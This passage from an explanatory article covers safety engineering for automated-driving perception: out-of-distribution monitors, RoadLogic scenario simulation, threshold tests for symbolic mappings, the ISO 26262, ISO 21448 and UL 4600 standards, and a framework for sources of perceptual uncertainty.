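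Other monitors detect unfamiliar conditions. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) describes one that uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. If the network reconstructs a new image badly, the image is probably unlike the training data. The car could then slow down, or stop somewhere safe if the problem lasts. But the detector can still miss a pedestrian in an image that looks familiar.

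A monitor that checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 checks will raise one about every 17 minutes. That is too often for an emergency stop, so the graded response described earlier for uncertain facts makes sense here too.

### Scenarios and threshold tests

Simulation can find some failures before monitors have to respond to them on the road. In March 2026, *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* presented RoadLogic, an open-source tool that generates simulations from abstract scenario descriptions. An overtaking scenario, for instance, specifies that car 1 starts 10 to 20 m behind car 2 in the same lane, moves to car 2's left, and ends 5 to 10 m ahead of it in the same lane. The ASP solver plans this on a grid with cells one metre long and one lane wide. A motion planner then turns the plan into realistic driving, and a monitor checks the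 recorded movements against the description. If they don't match, RoadLogic rejects the simulation and makes a new plan.

The team tested seven scenarios, with ten simulations of each. All the simulations matched their descriptions, and most took minutes to generate. But simulations of the same scenario were very similar, because the solver tends to change only the last steps of a plan. Randomly varying the starting distances and other settings produced much more variety, but also some failed simulations and timeouts.

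One simulation met every condition in a description of overtaking, but no overtake took place. Car 1 moved left and got ahead, and then car 2 changed lanes and ended up behind it. The description had not required car 2 to stay in its lane. A predicate such as `overtakes(X,Y)` can have the same gap if its definition checks only a few moments of the manoeuvre.

RoadLogic tests no perception software. To test the mapping, engineers would have to generate camera and lidar data from the simulated scene, run the detector, and compare the resulting facts with the simulator's exact positions. They also need scenes close to the mapping's thresholds, where small errors change the facts. If `near(17)` starts below 15 m and ends above 17 m, a useful test moves the object through these distances:

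| Distance | Expected result | What the step tests |
|---|---|---|
| 15.1 m | not near | the fact doesn't start too early |
| 14.9 m | near | the fact starts |
| 16.9 m | near | the fact doesn't end too early |
| 17.1 m | not near | the fact ends |

The order of the test distances matters, because the result at 16.9 m should depend on whether the object has already been closer than 15 m. The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of thresholds. Ten independent thresholds with one test value on each side already give 1,024 combinations.

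These tests check whether the program applies its thresholds correctly, but the thresholds may be in the wrong place. Engineers can check for aliasing, where similar scenes that need different actions produce the same facts. For example, if the car is travelling at 10 m/s, braking may avoid a collision with a child 14 m ahead but not with one 13 m ahead. Engineers can also compare two scenes that need the same action, such as a child at 14.9 m and at 15.1 m. If the car brakes hard in one and keeps its speed in the other, its rules depend too heavily on the cut-off.

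Bozzato and colleagues' scene generator could help find such pairs. It starts from an existing scene, assigns a penalty to every object it adds or removes, and searches for the change with the lowest total penalty that makes the scene challenging. For example, if engineers suspect that the car stops in the wrong place when both a stop sign and a stop line are present, they could ask for the smallest change that adds both to a scene. The prototype only adds and removes objects, so it would also need to move them for threshold tests.

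### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the established safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software bug. But a detector can miss a motorcycle even when nothing is broken. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard, which arises from insufficiencies in the intended function, including the limits of sensors and algorithms. Under this standard, developers identify the conditions that trigger such failures, such as low sun or an unusual vehicle, and reduce the resulting risk. They also search for hazardous scenarios that they don't yet know about.

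UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. It doesn't prescribe a set of tests that every car must pass. For a symbolic mapping, a convincing safety case would have to justify the vocabulary and thresholds as well as the rules, and explain what the car does when an object fits none of the defined classes.

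Czarnecki and Salay's framework helps to organise that evidence. They describe perception as a triangle linking a concept, the real situations it covers and the sensor data from those situations. A safety requirement specifies which facts the car must establish, at what range and how quickly, and how much uncertainty is acceptable in each situation. Seven factors contribute to the uncertainty, and the table applies them to the person with the bicycle.

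| Source of uncertainty | Example | Way to assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | does someone pushing a bicycle count as a pedestrian? | expert review, disagreement between annotators |
| Development data | too few such people in the training and test data | counts for each kind of situation |
| Situation | the person is far away or partly hidden | tests at different distances and levels of occlusion |
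| Sensors | the camera's resolution is too low | tests with different sensor properties |
| Labels | an annotator marked the person as a cyclist | comparison of several annotators' labels |
| Trained model | the network learned to rely on the bicycle | confidence measures |
| Operation | the camera has shifted since calibration | frequency of unfamiliar inputs |

Even a careful definition leaves some uncertainty about the concept. Czarnecki and Salay define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. Under this definition, someone pushing a bicycle on the road is a pedestrian, but if "road" excludes the pavement, someone about to step off the kerb isn't yet one. Two annotators could label that person differently, and the detector would learn from both labels.

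The framework is a proposal and leaves measuring the effect of each factor to future work. It also ends with the estimated state of the world, such as a person 1.8 m from the lane centre. A symbolic mapping with a cut-off of 1.75 m then classifies the person as outside the lane, so a 5 cm error in the estimated distance is enough to make that fact false.
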